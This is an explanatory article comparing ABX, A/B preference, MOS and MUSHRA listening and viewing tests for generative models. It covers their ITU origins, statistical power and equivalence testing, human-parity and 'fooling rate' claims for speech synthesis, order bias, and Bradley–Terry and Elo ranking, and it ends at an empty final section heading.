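# A/B, ABX, MOS and MUSHRA tests for generated audio, images, text and video: what each measures and when to use it

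## Four ways of asking people about generated media

Subjective evaluation measures quality through human judgement. Researchers apply it to generative models, the AI systems that produce speech, music, images, video or text on request, because people will listen to, look at or read the output. The person who judges is the rater, and the clip, picture or passage they judge is the stimulus. Four designs are common: the ABX test, the A/B preference test, the mean opinion score (MOS) and MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". They yield different kinds of evidence, and two models that look equal under one design can look clearly different under another.

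### One sentence, two systems, four tests

Suppose a company has built a new text-to-speech system to replace its current one. Both systems read "I like apples" aloud. Raters could judge the two clips in any of the following ways (the results are invented).

| Test | What the rater hears | What the rater has to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABX | The old clip as A, the new clip as B, and X, a copy of one of them | "Is X the same as A or the same as B?" | Share of correct answers: 74%, where guessing gives 50% |
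| A/B preference | Both clips | "Which of the two sounds better?" | Share of votes for the new system: 60% |
| MOS | One clip at a time | "Is the quality of this speech excellent, good, fair, poor or bad?" | Average on a scale from 5 down to 1: old 3.9, new 4.1 |
| MUSHRA | Both clips, a human recording of the sentence, a hidden copy of that recording, and degraded versions of it | "How good is each clip, from 0 to 100?" | One score per system: old 68, new 75 |

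On each trial of an ABX test, X is randomly either the old clip or the new one. *Generative Adversarial Network based Voice Conversion* (2025), a survey of methods for changing one speaker's voice into another's, describes the test this way. *A Survey of Advancing Audio Super-Resolution and Bandwidth Extension* (2026) uses the name for a different task, in which listeners judge similarity by picking whichever of two candidates is closer to a reference. Readers of an ABX result therefore have to check which task the listeners performed.

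A preference test can also measure how strongly raters prefer one sample to another. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, has a method for this called comparison category rating. Raters rate one sample against another on a seven-point scale, according to *ITU-T P.800 methods*, a product sheet from the test laboratory FORCE Technology. The scale usually runs from -3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), and the average rating is the comparison MOS, or CMOS.

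In absolute category rating (ACR), people rate one stimulus at a time on labelled categories, and the MOS is the average of their ratings. Studies differ more in what raters are asked than in how the score is calculated. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) reports that speech researchers mostly ask about "naturalness" and leave each listener to decide what the word means.

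A MUSHRA rater works at a screen with one slider per clip and can switch between clips at will. The MUSHRA standard, ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), defines the degraded versions as two copies of the original, one without the sound above 3.5 kHz, close to an old telephone line, and one without the sound above 7 kHz. Raters learn in advance that they must give at least one clip 100, because the unaltered reference is among the clips.

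### Telling apart, preferring and rating

ABX shows whether people can tell two outputs apart, an A/B preference test shows which one they prefer, and MOS and MUSHRA show how good they think each output is.

These tests can give very different results for the same two systems. Suppose the old voice is warm and slightly muffled, the new one is bright and crisp, and half the listeners prefer each. Listeners would score close to 100% in an ABX test, split evenly in a preference test, and perhaps give both voices a MOS of 4. Customers would notice if the new voice replaced the old one, and half would like it less, but a manager who saw only the even split might conclude that they wouldn't notice. If both systems are bad, 90% of listeners may prefer the new one and still give it a MOS of only 2.1, against 1.6 for the old one.

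If raters reliably prefer one output without knowing which system made it, they must be able to tell the two apart. But people can also notice a difference without preferring either output.

Separate ratings can also hide a difference that a direct comparison would reveal. In an example from ITU, listeners agree that system A is better than system B when they compare the two directly. If the same listeners compare each system only with the reference, the difference may disappear from their scores. MUSHRA puts all the versions on one screen for that reason. However, *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) describes standard MUSHRA as sensitive but hard to run at scale, and ACR as easy to scale but less sensitive at high quality, where the scores of good systems bunch together near the top.

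### Experimental and statistical terms

A reference is a high-quality version, such as the human recording of "I like apples", that raters compare the others against. An anchor is a version that the experimenter has degraded on purpose. It sets the lower part of the scale by giving all raters the same example of poor quality.

Blinding means the rater does not know which system made which clip. In a double-blind test, the person running the session does not know either. Random order helps the experimenter tell whether a low score came from the clip or from its place in the sequence, which would be impossible if every listener heard the clips in the same order.

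An experimenter must also decide whether the same raters will judge both voices. If they do, a strict listener is strict with both, and the strictness cancels out when the scores are compared. With separate groups, a harsher group can make a system look worse than it is, and the experimenter needs more raters to average this out. Sharing raters also has a drawback, because hearing one clip affects how a rater judges the next. King says listeners compare implicitly even when they hear clips one at a time, so a system's score depends strongly on what else was in the test. He advises readers to ignore any comparison between MOS values from different listening tests.

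The labels from "bad" to "excellent" form an ordinal scale. They have a meaningful order, but the step from poor to fair may not be as large as the step from good to excellent. Averaging assumes equal steps, so a MOS treats the labels as if they formed an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, where equal steps are equal amounts. Experts differ on how strict to be about this. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) classes both MOS and MUSHRA scores as ordinal and recommends statistical tests based on the ranking of scores. ITU also accepts analysis of variance, which compares averages, for MUSHRA.

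Every result from a sample of raters is uncertain, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain. If an experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. If 30 of 50 listeners prefer the new voice, the interval runs from about 46% to 74%. It includes 50%, so the wider public might well be evenly split. If 120 of 200 listeners prefer it, the share is still 60%, but the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%.

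Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Suppose 60% of all listeners prefer the new voice. With one vote from each of 50 listeners and the usual 5% significance level, a test would detect the preference about one time in four. With 200 listeners, it would do so about four times in five. Failing to find a difference in a small test is therefore poor evidence that two systems are equal. Cooper and colleagues tell reviewers to be cautious about claims that systems are "equivalent" when those claims rest on a non-significant result. The ITU is stricter, and accepts a finding of no difference only if the experimenter can show that weak test material or some other flaw did not cause it.

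### Two meanings of "A/B test"

In research on generated speech, an A/B test is usually the side-by-side comparison described above. In software companies, the term usually means a randomised experiment in a live product. The company in the example could randomly assign half its users to the old voice and half to the new one, then compare how many people in each group finish an audio article or return the next day. No user hears both voices or has to say which is better.

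A direct comparison and a live product trial can favor different versions. A listener may prefer the livelier voice in a ten-second comparison but tire of it over an hour. A new voice may also sound better but take longer to start speaking. That delay would hardly matter in a listening test with prepared clips, but it could drive users away. Calling the comparison an "A/B preference test" and the product trial a "live A/B experiment" helps distinguish them.

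### Where the tests come from

These methods are older than today's generative models. ABX became popular for testing whether listeners could hear any difference between two pieces of audio equipment, such as amplifiers. The rating methods grew out of telephony, broadcasting and audio coding. Five ITU standards matter most here. The prefix ITU-T marks standards from the ITU's telecommunication branch, and ITU-R marks those from its radio and broadcasting branch.

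- ITU-T P.800 deals with telephone speech. The version in force is ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), which added comparison category rating to the older methods.
- ITU-T P.910 deals with video in multimedia applications. The newest edition is ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), which ITU approved on 29 July. ITU's edition of 2023 contains absolute ratings, graded comparisons and simple pair comparisons.
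- ITU-R BT.500 deals with television pictures and goes back to 1974. ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) separates tests of how good a system is under the best conditions from tests of how well it holds up when transmission is imperfect.
- ITU-R BS.1116, first published in 1994, deals with audio flaws so slight that listeners would miss them without strict experimental control. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) therefore calls for expert listeners only.
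- ITU-R BS.1534, first published in 2001, is the MUSHRA standard. The European Broadcasting Union had tried the telephone methods on broadcast material. None of them combined an absolute scale, a comparison with a reference and narrow confidence intervals from a reasonable number of listeners.

### Why a generator is harder to judge than a codec

Much of this work concerned codecs, programs that compress a signal for storage or transmission and then rebuild it. Because a codec is meant to reproduce an original, ITU's BS.1116 counts any difference a listener perceives between the reference and another stimulus as an impairment. Brightening a singer's voice is therefore an error, even if some listeners enjoy the result.

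A prompt, by contrast, has many good answers. King illustrates this for speech with the sentence "I like apples". A speaker might stress any one of the three words, and the text does not specify which. If the human recording stresses "apples" and the new system stresses "like", every rater will hear the difference, but without a context neither reading is wrong. A rater who marks the system down merely for departing from the recording shows reference-matching bias, an error that codec testers did not need to guard against.

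*Speech Synthesis Evaluation*, by Wagner, Beskow and colleagues, traces the problem to the standards' origin in testing transmission systems, where engineers can easily define the undisturbed signal. No version of speech is ideal in every situation. A skilled actor's delivery of a poem, for example, would sound absurd on a telephone enquiry line. The paper cites research in which some listeners preferred a robot to sound like a robot, and a study in which people preferred human voices for more complex tasks. A human recording is therefore one of several good answers, and it may not be the best one for a given product.

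Anchors also transfer badly to generated speech. They are made by removing high frequencies, which imitates a narrow transmission channel, but a speech generator may produce clean, full sound and stress the wrong word. The ITU says anchors should ideally have flaws similar to those of the systems under test. Cooper and colleagues write that no true MUSHRA test exists for text-to-speech because suitable anchors are missing, and they call the tests researchers run "MUSHRA-like".

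The contrast has exceptions. Listeners can compare an imitation of a particular person's voice with recordings of that person. They can also compare audio whose lost frequencies have been restored with the full recording. Translations and summaries are an intermediate case because they must agree with a source text, but many different wordings are acceptable.

Standards for evaluating generated media have come slowly. ITU (1994) published P.85, a listening test for machine-produced speech, but Sityaev, Knill and Burrows (2006) noted in *Comparison of the ITU-t p.85 standard to other methods* that it had not been widely accepted. ITU later published a standard for text chatbots, *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (2022). For video, the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) argues in *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)* that asking people to rate "the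 quality of this video" is too broad. It wants raters to judge qualities such as lip movement, plausibility and agreement with the prompt. In June 2026 ITU took up *Subjective evaluation of text quality in passive applications* (2026), a planned standard for machine-written text such as summaries and translations, scheduled for December 2027. Raters would judge the text both by itself and against the input.

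## ABX tests: can people tell two outputs apart?

An engineer who shrinks a text-to-speech model to fit on a phone usually hopes that nobody will hear the change. An ABX test checks this directly, because raters who cannot hear the change can only guess whether X is the old clip or the new one.

### Running the test

1. The experimenter prepares pairs of clips that differ only in the thing under test, such as the same sentence from the full model and from the shrunken one, and sets them to the same loudness.
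2. For every trial, software picks X at random from A and B and hides the choice from the rater and the experimenter.
3. The rater plays A, B and X, usually as often as they like, and answers "A" or "B". A rater who hears no difference has to guess.
4. After a number of trials fixed beforehand, the experimenter counts the correct answers and works out how often a pure guesser would do as well.

Differences in loudness matter more in ABX tests than in most others. Cooper and colleagues warn that they affect ratings of naturalness. In an ABX test, a rater who notices only that one clip is louder can score 100%. Short clips help because people remember the fine detail of a sound for only a few seconds.

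W. A. Munson and Mark Gardner of Bell Labs described the ABX procedure in 1950. Their listeners heard A, B and X once each, in that order, and said whether X was more like A or B. In *High-Resolution Subjective Testing Using a Double-Blind Comparator* (Clark, 1982), David Clark of the ABX Company presented a box for comparing audio equipment in this way and suggested standards for matching the two signals. Early hardware revealed the answer because the switch paused briefly between A and B, but not between A and X when X was A. Clark's group fixed this by adding the same short gap to every switch. A web page can also reveal the answer if it loads one file faster than another.

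ABX tests also work for images. *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley*, a study of how people see human-like faces, showed participants two faces and then one of them again. Each pair appeared in all four possible orders, so participants could not raise their scores by habitually choosing the more recent face.

### Twelve right out of sixteen

Suppose a rater gets 12 of 16 trials right. Sixteen right-or-wrong answers can come out in 65,536 ways, all equally likely if the rater is guessing. At least 12 answers are right in 2,517 of those ways, so the probability of a guesser doing this well is about 0.038. That is below the customary 5% threshold, so the experimenter concludes that the rater can hear a difference. Eleven right answers would not be enough, because a guesser gets at least 11 right about one time in ten.

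This protects well against false alarms but poorly against misses. A rater who hears a real difference, and would be right 60% of the time over thousands of trials, reaches 12 out of 16 only about 17% of the time. Les Leventhal, a psychologist at the University of Manitoba, made this point to the Audio Engineering Society in 1985, and Stereophile's *The Highs & Lows of Double-Blind Testing* brought it to hi-fi enthusiasts. The figures below follow from the error rates Leventhal calculated.

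| Trials | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing if truly right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 17% | 45% | 80% | 98% |
| 50 | 32 | 34% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An experimenter can also lower the pass mark, but more guessers will then pass. If 10 out of 16 counted as a pass, the 60% rater would pass 53% of the time and a guesser would pass 23% of the time, according to the same table in Stereophile.

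A listener who is right 60% of the time may be hearing the difference on one trial in five and guessing on the rest, since about half of the guesses will be right. The share of trials on which they hear the difference is often easier to interpret than the raw score. Two papers in the Audio Engineering Society's journal show how to put confidence limits on this share: *A Bayesian Analysis of A-B Listening Tests* (1988) and *Transformed Binomial Confidence Limits for Listening Tests* (1989). The later paper reports that the two methods often give markedly different limits.

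With several raters, the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether the claim is about individuals or the group. If 20 people who can't hear the difference each do 16 trials, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them gets 12 or more right, and that person may seem to have unusually good hearing. Pooling everyone's answers avoids this but can hide a listener who does hear the difference. If one listener in ten hears it every time and the others guess, the expected pooled score is only 55%.

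### What a failed test leaves open

A rater who scores 8 out of 16 has done no better than guessing, but may still be able to hear the difference. Someone who hears it on 40% of trials and guesses on the rest will be right 70% of the time, and would score 8 or lower in about 7% of such tests. That is above the usual 5% cutoff, so a score of 8 does not rule out such a rater.

Clark rejected Leventhal's criticism in a 1986 letter to Stereophile. He wrote that the testers could not be wrongly concluding that differences were inaudible, because "we never formally conclude that any difference is inaudible". John Atkinson, who had also organised blind tests, was astonished. He replied that people had used null results from short tests to claim exactly that differences were inaudible. Clark was right that the statistics don't permit this conclusion, but Atkinson was objecting that people drew it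 anyway, and they have kept doing so since the argument over amplifiers ended.

An experimenter who wants to show that two outputs are the same needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, which might be 60% correct for the shrunken speech model. The starting assumption is that raters are right at least 60% of the time, and the experimenter needs enough evidence to reject it. With 100 trials, that takes a score of 51 or lower, which raters who are right 60% of the time would get in only about 4% of tests.

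Even two identical outputs can fail this test. With 100 trials, the limit is 51 correct answers, and people who are guessing stay within it only about 62% of the time. That rises to nearly 90% with 200 trials, where the limit is 108.

Researchers have to set the margin before collecting data, because afterwards they could choose one that the result satisfies. The margin also depends on the use, so 60% correct answers might be acceptable for a podcast app but not for an archive of studio recordings.

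Bored raters are a greater danger in an equivalence test than in an ordinary ABX test. Raters who click at random make a real difference harder to detect, which helps an experimenter who is trying to show that there is none. The test should therefore include some pairs with a small but known audible difference. If the raters miss those as well, their failure to hear a difference in the main pairs is very weak evidence that those pairs sound the same.

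### Why ABX is harder than a direct choice

The percentage correct depends on the task as well as on the size of the difference. Signal detection theory, which models decisions made from noisy impressions, separates these two effects with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). The same clip makes a slightly different impression each time someone hears it, so d′ is the distance between the average impressions of A and B, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions. A d′ of 0 means the clips are indistinguishable, while a d′ of 1 means they differ on average but the two sets of impressions overlap heavily.

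In a direct two-way choice, the rater hears both clips and answers a question such as "Which one has more hiss?" The rater is right when the clip with more hiss also sounds to them like it has more. The probability of this is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. When d′ is 1, the probability is 76%.

An ABX rater in effect judges which of A and B has more hiss, and whether X lies above or below the midpoint between them. The answer is right if both judgements are right, or if both are wrong, because the errors cancel. *d' for ABX Paradigm*, Knoblauch's manual page for a statistical program, describes two strategies a rater might follow and refers to Macmillan and Creelman's textbook *Detection Theory*. The equations are in the program's code, *R/dprime.ABX.R*.

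- **Independent observations.** The rater has learned from earlier trials where the midpoint lies and compares X with it. The probability of a correct answer is Φ(d′/√2)Φ(d′/2) + Φ(−d′/√2)Φ(−d′/2).
- **Differencing.** The rater picks whichever of A and B seems closer to X. This amounts to estimating the midpoint afresh from two noisy impressions, so the rater makes more mistakes. The probability is Φ(d′/√2)Φ(d′/√6) + Φ(−d′/√2)Φ(−d′/√6).

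| d′ | Direct two-way choice | ABX, independent observations | ABX, differencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 92% | 88% |

Differencing is probably the better model for most speech tests, where each trial uses a new sentence and the rater has no fixed midpoint to learn. Instead of solving the equations, researchers can look up d′ in published tables, such as those in *Tables of d′ for variable-standard discrimination paradigms* (Kaplan, Macmillan and Creelman, 1978).

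ABX is harder than the direct choice, so it needs many more trials. An 80% chance of detecting a d′ of 1 requires a little over 20 trials of the direct choice, but between 150 and 225 trials of ABX. The direct choice is therefore better whenever the experimenter can say what to listen for. ABX is worth the extra trials when nobody knows how a change will affect the output, because the rater may use any difference.

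### When the output should stay the same

ABX fits cases where one output is supposed to be a copy of the other. Codecs are the classic example. Vocoders, which turn a speech system's internal description of a sound into an audible waveform, are another. An engineer can convert a human recording into that description, rebuild the sound, and test whether listeners can tell the result from the recording. ABX can also test whether people can tell a watermarked file from the original, since a watermark is a signal that marks a file as machine-made and that nobody is supposed to hear or see.

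Researchers can also use ABX answers to steer a generator. In *MAME*, a vision experiment, eight people compared generated images with reference images in ABX trials. The software kept adjusting each image according to their answers to find how far it could differ from the reference before people noticed.

ABX tests of shrunken models need more care. Quantisation, for example, stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, ABX shows whether people can detect the loss of precision. But many current speech systems are unpredictable because, as King explains, they choose at random among the many ways of saying a sentence. Using the same random numbers for both models may not help, because a tiny rounding error early in a clip can change the rest of it. The two clips then differ in rhythm or emphasis, and raters identify X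 easily even if the smaller model is just as good.

Two clips that one unchanged model makes from the same text can differ as much as clips from two different models. An ABX score near 100% for two separately generated clips is therefore almost no evidence about the models that made them. The test is even less informative for written text, because a reader can match X to A or B by comparing the words. An experimenter can check for this problem by running an ABX test on separate outputs from the old model. If raters can tell those apart too, the project needs a preference test or a rating test.

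### Picking the closer voice

Some researchers also use "ABX" for a similarity test. X may be a recording of the person whose voice two systems are meant to imitate, while A and B are the systems' outputs. The rater says which output sounds more like X. In voice conversion, X can instead be the converted clip, while A is a recording of the original speaker and B is a recording of the target speaker.

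The first version has no built-in correct answer, so a 50% result instead means that neither system came closer on balance, and both may be very good or very bad. The second version can make a weak system look better than it is. If the original speaker has a deep voice and the target a high one, raising the pitch may be enough to make most raters choose the target, even if nobody who knew the target would mistake the output for that person.

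Similarity to one recording also differs slightly from sounding like the person. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a system that imitates a speaker from a short sample. When raters scored how similar clips were to that speaker, the system's clips averaged 4.61, while genuine recordings of the same speaker averaged 4.13. This is probably because the system copies the manner and room sound of the sample, whereas real people vary from one sentence to the next. A rater who picks the closer voice may be rewarding that copying.

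### Claims of human parity

Speech researchers have often claimed that a system matches human recordings because a test found no significant difference. *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this by defining "human-level quality" on a set of test sentences as quality scores that do not differ significantly from those of the matching human recordings. Under this definition alone, a weak experiment makes the claim easier to support, because a test with fewer raters is less likely to detect a difference.

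Tan and colleagues tested VITS, an earlier system, on 50 sentences with 20 judges each. When judges rated clips one at a time, VITS had a MOS of 4.49 and the human recordings had 4.52 (p = 0.24), so VITS met the definition of human-level quality. When judges compared the clips side by side, VITS scored 0.19 points worse than the recordings on a scale from -3 to +3 (p = 0.0003). Side-by-side comparison was more sensitive to the difference.

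Tan and colleagues therefore require side-by-side comparisons of at least 50 sentences, with more than 20 native speakers judging each one. Their system passed with an average of -0.01, which is far stronger evidence than a tie on MOS. However, they say the average must be "close to 0" without saying how close. A proper equivalence test would set a margin, perhaps 0.1 points either way, and require the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside it.

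*VALL-E 2* provides weaker evidence for its claim. Its system scored 0.033 points above human recordings on 40 test cases, which the paper treats as a sign of human parity. The results table gives a margin of error for the similarity ratings but not for this comparison, so a reader cannot tell how far below human recordings the system's true score might be.

These claims have another weakness that a larger sample would not fix. An average of zero means that neither side won, but listeners can still tell the clips apart, as with the warm and crisp voices that split the vote evenly. To find out whether synthetic speech passes for human, researchers have to ask listeners whether they think it is human.

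### "Real or generated?"

In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) played listeners one clip at a time and asked whether it came from a person or a machine. The share of a system's clips that listeners call human is its "human fooling rate". The 135 listeners were native speakers of American English, recruited online, and gave more than 30,300 ratings across all the tests. At least 30 people rated each system on 30 sentences. Because listeners don't have to match one clip to another, the test suits generators that read the same sentence in different ways.

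On three widely used collections of recordings, listeners judged real human speech to be human only 74% of the time. A system has to match that rate, so one that scores above 50% can still fall well short. StyleTTS2, for example, fooled listeners 61% of the time on one collection, where real recordings were judged human 78% of the time. Its developers had reported that it beat human recordings by 0.28 points in side-by-side comparisons on the same collection.

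Varadhan and colleagues also used more expressive, conversational recordings by professional actors and added two commercial systems. The last column below gives d′, calculated by comparing the published rates at which listeners labeled real clips and synthetic clips "human".

| Source of the clip | Judged human | d′ from real speech |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 71.5% | 0.0 |
| Human recordings | 70.7% | – |
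| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 69.9% | 0.0 |
| F5-TTS | 50.3% | 0.5 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 44.6% | 0.7 |
| XTTS | 41.8% | 0.8 |
| StyleTTS2 | 38.6% | 0.8 |
| VoiceCraft | 30.5% | 1.1 |

The two commercial systems did about as well as the actors. Each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the result rules out a ten-point gap but not a five-point one. The open systems did clearly worse. After extra training on 40 hours of the expressive speech, F5-TTS rose only slightly, to 52%, and VoiceCraft rose to 43%.

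In a smaller follow-up, 15 raters also marked what had revealed that a clip was generated. For the open systems, they most often chose a digital-sounding voice (36%), unnatural pauses (23%) and flat delivery (21%). Developers can use these answers to decide what to fix, which they can't do from a fooling rate alone.

These listeners knew that some clips were fake and had been told to listen for robotic sound, odd pauses and similar clues. People answering the phone get no such warning and would probably catch fewer fakes. The mix of clips also matters. Human speech was only one of six sources in the first experiment, and a listener who expected an even split might have called more clips human. Fooling rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless each is set against how often listeners judged real speech to be human in the same test.

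Speech systems have improved since the 2025 study. In the November 2026 revision of his survey, King calls the arrival of speech natural enough to deceive listeners a "step change" after decades of gradual improvement. But the fooling rate may not matter to a company whose customers know they are talking to a machine, because customers can prefer a voice that is obviously synthetic.

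## A/B preference tests: which output do people prefer?

A company replacing the voice in its app mainly needs to know which voice customers prefer. In an A/B preference test, each rater hears the same sentence from two systems, without knowing which system produced which clip, and picks the clip they prefer. Raters don't have to agree on what "good" or "fair" means, because they only compare two clips.

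StepFun's *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese AI company runs A/B preference tests. StepFun chose them over MOS because, in its view, MOS needs highly trained raters and even they apply inconsistent standards. It first checks that candidate raters can hear small differences, then keeps the same raters throughout. Software picks the pairs and their order at random, and raters must give a reason for each choice. Staff check some answers during the test and afterwards review the cases where raters disagreed most. This final review could introduce bias, because raters may disagree simply over taste, and a reviewer who knows which clip is StepFun's could settle those cases in the company's favor.

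### Wording the question and the answers

Which output raters prefer depends on what they think they are judging. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) asked listeners which recording they would prefer for everyday listening. StepFun's *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) asked which clip sounded more like a real person speaking naturally. A clear but slightly stiff voice could win the first test and lose the second, so a win rate means little without the wording of the question.

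The experimenter also decides whether raters may decline to choose. In a forced-choice test they may not, so raters with no preference have to guess. Forced choice can reveal faint preferences that raters would not otherwise report, but it hides how many raters had a preference. Two identical clips would split the vote evenly, and so would a warm voice and a crisp voice that each appeal to half the audience.

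A "no preference" button separates these cases. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* reports the share of listeners who chose one of the clips ("decisiveness") and the share who chose A minus the share who chose B. If 45 of 100 listeners choose the new voice, 30 choose the old one and 25 have no preference, decisiveness is 75% and the new voice leads by 15 points. Decisiveness should be close to 100% for the warm and crisp voices and near zero for identical clips, while the lead should be near zero in both cases.

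Some tests split the middle answer into "both good" and "both bad". This takes the rater no extra effort and lets the experimenter see when the winning clip is only the better of two bad ones.

Analysts often drop ties because the binomial test, the usual significance test for preferences, allows only two outcomes. In the example above, the new voice then wins 45 of the 75 remaining votes, or 60%. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side, which would give 57.5%. Both figures are valid, but a reader needs the number of ties to convert one into the other.

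Frequent ties in a preference test may mean that the test material was too easy, not that the two systems are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 106,000 votes between pairs of chatbots and found that ties were about 37% more likely when the user's question was very easy, and about 35% more likely when it was highly objective. How close the two chatbots were in the ranking made almost no difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found a different pattern in similar data, with a median tie rate of 11% across well-tested pairs of chatbots and 21% among closely matched ones. The studies may have counted different votes, since ties made up 30–40% of Tang and colleagues' data. If two voices often tie in a test, harder sentences might still show a difference between them.

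### Grading the difference

A rater can also say how much better one clip is than the other, using the comparison MOS (CMOS) scale from -3 to +3, where 0 means "about the same".

The average score (CMOS) can contradict the majority vote. Suppose 60 listeners find the new voice slightly better (+1) and 40 find it worse (-2). The new voice wins 60% of the votes but has a CMOS of -0.2. A company that wants to please most of its customers might still switch, while one that wants to avoid complaints might not. Publishing the full spread of answers lets readers work out both the vote and the average.

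CMOS also inherits the problem of unequal steps, since the average treats two "slightly better" answers as worth one "better".

### Playing each pair in both orders

A listener has to remember the first clip while hearing the second, which can bias the result. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 46 people judged spoken responses and tended to favour whatever they had heard last. This recency bias was between two and three points on the rating scale and persisted after the analysis controlled for differences in audio quality.

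Suppose a new voice is exactly as good as the old one, but listeners pick the clip played second 55% of the time. If the new voice always plays second, it will win 55% of the votes, and a large enough test will show a statistically significant preference for it. Playing the new voice second in exactly half the trials brings its expected share back to 50%. Random order does the same on average, but in a small test it can put one voice second much more often than the other.

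Automated judges need this precaution too. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that an AI speech judge's choices shifted by 10 to 15 percentage points depending on the order of the clips. When the researchers averaged the results from both orders, the judge showed almost no preference.

Order seems to matter less for text. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), people rated several translations on one screen, and position had a negligible effect in practice. Readers can look back at an earlier translation, which probably helps. A translation did score slightly lower, by about half a point, when a stronger system's output appeared beside it.

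### From votes to a win rate

For two systems, the result is the win rate, the share of decisive votes that went to the new voice. If the votes are independent, its 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the win rate and n is the number of votes. For the earlier example of 120 wins out of 200, it gives 53% to 67%.

Listening tests often break the assumption that votes are independent. Suppose the 200 votes came from 10 listeners who each judged 20 sentences. A listener who likes bright voices will keep voting for the bright voice, so their later votes add little information. If any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 200 votes then carry as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 48% to 72%, which includes 50%, so the apparent winner may not be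 preferred at all. Recruiting more listeners helps far more than adding sentences for the same ten people.

### Ranking more than two systems

Win rates don't rank systems reliably when the systems face different opponents. A voice that wins 80% of its comparisons against weak systems may be worse than one that wins 55% against strong ones. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer point out in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) that ranking them requires a model that accounts for which systems were compared with each other.

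The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every system a positive number, its strength, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b),

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Software then searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so in the model A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also beats C 60% of the time, B is 1.5 times as strong as C. A is then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C, and should beat it with probability 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. The model can predict this even if nobody has compared A with C.

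Leaderboards usually convert strengths into points like those of the Elo system for rating chess players. A score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant such as 1,000 to keep the numbers positive. Multiplying a strength by ten therefore adds 400 points, and the same gap in points always means the same odds.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
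| 35 | 55% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In the example, A leads B by 70 points and C by 141. The constant is arbitrary, so a score of 1,100 on one leaderboard is not comparable with 1,100 on another. The 400 is also a convention. The general formula in *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the analyst choose how many points represent odds of ten to one.

Unlike this conversion, true Elo ratings change after every vote, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. With a typical step size of 32, a system with a 64% chance of winning gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't. Recent votes therefore count for more than old ones, and the same votes in a different order give different ratings. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but for a fixed set of audio clips it is better to fit Bradley–Terry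 to all the votes at once.

Analysts can extend the model in several ways. Sun and colleagues add a term for any general tendency to choose the output in position A. The Davidson extension, which *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) applies to experts' judgements of paintings, adds ties:

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)).

The number ν, which the software estimates from the votes, describes how readily raters declare a tie. With ν at 0.5, two equally strong systems would tie 20% of the time and win 40% each. The model assumes that ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows, an assumption that Tang and colleagues' data call into question.

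### When preferences run in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single strength score, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of listeners rank three voices A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the model gives all three voices the same strength. They tie on the leaderboard, and the model predicts an even split for each pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

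*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such circles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. Listeners might choose A over B for its clarity, B over C for its warmth, and C over A for its pace. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) reports a simulation in which about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three outputs produced a circle. Real tastes are not random mixtures, because nearly everyone dislikes some flaws, such as a crackling voice. Circles are therefore most likely among good systems with different styles.

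To check the fit, the experimenter compares the model's predicted win rate for each pair with the observed rate. If the model predicts 50% but the observed rate is 67%, and chance cannot explain the gap, the experimenter should publish the results pair by pair. A good fit does not prove that raters agree, however. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of rater in a group. To identify them, raters have to rank at least three outputs.

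### How many votes are enough?

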